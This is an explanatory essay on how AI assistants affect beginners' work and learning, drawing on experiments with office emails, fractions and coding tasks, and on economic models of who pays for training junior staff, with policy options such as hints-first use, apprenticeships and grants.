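Cruces and colleagues compared people with different levels of education, whereas most workplace trials compare people in the same job, hired for similar abilities. In late 2025 they gave 1,174 Argentinian adults an email from an invented boss at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. Participants had to read a short report, then reply explaining what had gone wrong and proposing a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1.

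Without AI, people who had completed more than half of a college course scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than people with less education. With AI, the gap was 0.14, which may be due to chance. The less educated group scored 1.24 standard deviations higher with AI than without it, which put them ahead of the more educated people who had no AI.

This is good news for people without a degree who are applying for office work, but it weakens the advantage new graduates used to have. The experiment probably overstates how far AI closes the gap in a real office, because the report contained everything participants needed to know. They didn't need the kind of knowledge people pick up on the job, such as which suppliers are unreliable.

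Both groups sent the assistant about three messages on average, but the more educated people gave it more detailed instructions. The less educated people were 10 percentage points more likely to copy its answer whole.

Skill in using AI seems to matter separately from education. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked 179 students, mostly engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days studying how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except a language model. The ChatGPT group did better on average in the exam that followed. Students tended to gain more if they were skilled at writing clear requests, filtering and verifying the answers, and refining them over several rounds. Those who lacked this skill gained little or did worse. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who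 gained.

The exam was about language models, which may explain part of this, since students who were good at using them may have found them easier to learn about. The students also rated their own skill in a survey beforehand, and those ratings could partly reflect confidence. A result more directly useful to employers is that scores varied less among the novices who also got a map of the essential topics and the order in which to study them.

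### Do people learn less when they work with AI?

A beginner who does well with AI may still be unable to do the work without it, or to notice when it is wrong. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested this in three randomised trials with 1,222 people (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). Participants worked on fractions or reading questions, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which had already been given the answers. After several problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems without help.

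| Results on the last three problems | Solved, had used AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, had used AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, a test that almost anyone with AI could pass. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. In the second trial, they tested everyone before the AI was available, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

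The loss was concentrated among people who had asked mainly for answers, who made up 61% of the AI group in the second trial. They solved 65% of the final problems. People who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as those who never had AI (77%). The few who had AI but ignored it solved 89%. People chose how to use the assistant, so the most motivated may have chosen hints, although the groups had done about equally well beforehand.

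The sessions took about 15 minutes and the test came immediately afterwards, so the trials cannot show whether the loss lasts or grows. Participants also earned the same for a skipped problem as for a solved one, so part of the drop may come from irritation at losing the assistant.

Cruces and colleagues did pay for good answers, and they found that using AI didn't lower later scores. After the emails, they took the assistant away and asked everyone about the case. Less educated participants who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, and more educated participants did about as well either way. These questions covered a problem participants had just worked on, whereas Liu and colleagues set new problems, which is a harder test of learning.

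Among people who got a lot of help from the AI, those who spent longer than average on the email did better on the follow-up than those who spent less time, by 0.67 standard deviations. The two groups' emails had been equally good, so a manager who saw only the emails could not have told who understood the problem.

Programming offers a closer parallel to learning on the job. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 developers to complete two short tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the AI group scored about 4 points lower. The gap was largest on debugging, probably because the developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

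The AI group did not finish significantly faster, because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing requests. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used AI | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions first, then handed over the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
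| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The table implies that the AI group averaged about 51%, which puts developers without AI at about 66%. The people who asked for explanations therefore learned about as much as those who had no assistant. The groups are tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. Both got their code from the AI, as the heaviest delegators did, but asked questions afterwards.

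Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so the result goes against his employer's commercial interest. Anthropic describes the developers as mostly junior, but more than half had coded for at least seven years, and they were beginners only with this library. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than chat assistants do, because an agent's user doesn't have to work out what to ask.

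AI can also teach. In a study cited by Kewenig and colleagues, people practised writing cover letters with a tool that showed them good AI-written examples. They later wrote better letters on their own than people who had received feedback from human editors. In Kewenig and colleagues' own experiment, workers who had to plan a brief before the AI drafted it remembered the topic better three days later.

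### Who pays for a beginner's training?

Even if beginners can learn with AI, a firm has to employ them while they learn. Suppose a trainee's pay and the time her seniors spend training her cost the firm £35,000 a year. If her routine work is also worth £35,000, the firm breaks even. If AI takes over enough of that work that her contribution falls to £20,000, the firm loses £15,000 a year, or £30,000 over two years of training.

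Once trained, she might be worth £12,000 a year more than her pay, so the firm would recover the cost of training her in two and a half years. But a rival that has trained nobody can offer her £8,000 more and still profit. If her firm matches the offer, it keeps only £4,000 a year, and recovering the cost takes seven and a half years. Each firm does better by hiring people others have trained, and if they all do so, they will eventually compete for a shrinking number of experienced staff.

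A firm that trains beginners risks losing them to competitors once they are skilled. Economists call this the poaching problem, drawing on Gary Becker's work on training. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* argues that firms used to accept this risk because juniors did valuable work while they learned, such as the 2,000 hours a year that a young professional could bill to clients.

In principle, beginners could pay for their own training by accepting lower wages, since they will earn more later. According to Ide, this stops working when AI does the junior tasks. A beginner usually has no savings, and a bank won't lend against skills it can't repossess. Her wage also can't fall below zero. All she can offer in return for training is her work, which AI has made less valuable.

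Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI* models how AI affects the profitability of training. It compares the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. For example, if a novice produces £20 of work an hour and a trained lawyer £60, the ratio is 3 and training is safe. If better AI raises these figures to £30 and £75, both people produce more, but the ratio drops to 2.5. Below the threshold, the firm has less knowledge left to sell to novices, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI could make it collapse. Whether AI helps or harms training therefore depends on whether it raises the output of experts faster than the output of AI working alone.

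In Ide's model, learning can suffer even if no junior job disappears. Only the best experts take on trainees, and each trainee ends up as skilled as her mentor. Suppose there are 100 trainees and each expert needs four, so the best 25 experts train them all. If AI takes over a quarter of the routine work, each expert needs only three. The best 25 then train 75 people, and the next 8 or so experts, who are less skilled, train the other 25. Output rises immediately because more experts are producing. But a quarter of the next generation has learned from weaker mentors and will pass on weaker skills, so growth can slow for a long time.

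The effect reverses if AI also cuts the time it takes to supervise a project. An expert who can run two projects with three trainees each teaches six people instead of four. Ide thinks the early evidence looks more like displacement, but nobody has yet tracked where displaced beginners go. The model also assumes that trainees learn equally from all routine work, but a trainee who learns little from filing loses little when AI does it.

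### Could new routes replace the old ones?

Autor and Thompson accept that firms can't all hire people who gained their experience elsewhere, but they expect new ways of training beginners to appear. Medical residencies, legal clerkships, trade apprenticeships and flight simulators already give novices supervised practice. Such schemes can last if trained people are valuable enough. But some are unpaid or charge the trainee, so they would suit people with family money better than the typical applicant for a clerical job.

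New kinds of work may appear too. About 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. Autor and Thompson caution that the people who benefit from new expertise are usually not those whose skills have lost value. This is a smaller problem for a 22-year-old than for a 50-year-old clerk, since the younger worker has fewer skills that can lose value.

AI tutors could replace some of the lost contact with senior colleagues, as the cover-letter study suggests. But Autor and Thompson point out that AI usually can't explain the tacit knowledge it has picked up. Human experts have the same problem, but a trainee can at least watch them work, for example when they deal with an angry tenant.

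A shortage of experienced staff would also matter less if AI learned to do their work. In chess, teams of a human and a computer could briefly beat either alone, but computers improved until human help no longer improved their play. An employer that expects this to happen in its office has little reason to train anyone. If the employer is wrong, it will find out only when its senior staff retire, and training replacements will take years.

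### Protecting junior work

Changing how beginners use AI has more evidence behind it than the other proposals, so an employer could start there. A trainee could write the first page of a paper before opening the chatbot, and then ask it to explain anything she doesn't understand. Kewenig and colleagues cite a study in which students who had to come up with ideas before consulting a language model did no better at first but gained the most on a later task without AI. This method may add little time while someone is learning, since Shen and Tamkin's AI users were not significantly faster than people working without it. A modern agent would save more time, and trainees would be more tempted to skip working on their own first.

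Anand and Idan recommend short training in directing and checking AI, along with simple standard procedures. Rousse and Scapini propose "AI-calibrated apprenticeship", in which novices learn partly through AI under human mentors. They illustrate it with the career of Maya, an accountant who learns to build AI-assisted business software, and describe their answer as exploratory.

Other proposals deal with the cost of training. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo suggests that trainees could agree to lower pay for an extended period after training. This would solve the poaching problem only if the agreement still applied when someone left, and it would put the cost on the trainee. Governments could also offer grants or loans. A loan would help with the difficulty Ide describes, because a government can lend where a bank won't. Rayo considers better education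 a more reasonable approach, since graduates who know the general principles of several fields could start above the level AI reaches alone. The article presents all of these as options and reports no trials.

Grants would be expensive if they mostly went to employers who would have hired anyway. Suppose a group of firms would take on 80 trainees without help and 100 with a grant of £5,000 each. The government would pay £500,000 for 20 extra posts, or £25,000 per extra post. Ide's model also suggests that, if it matters most whom beginners learn from, a grant that creates a post beside a weak mentor does less good than one that persuades the best officer in the department to take on another trainee.
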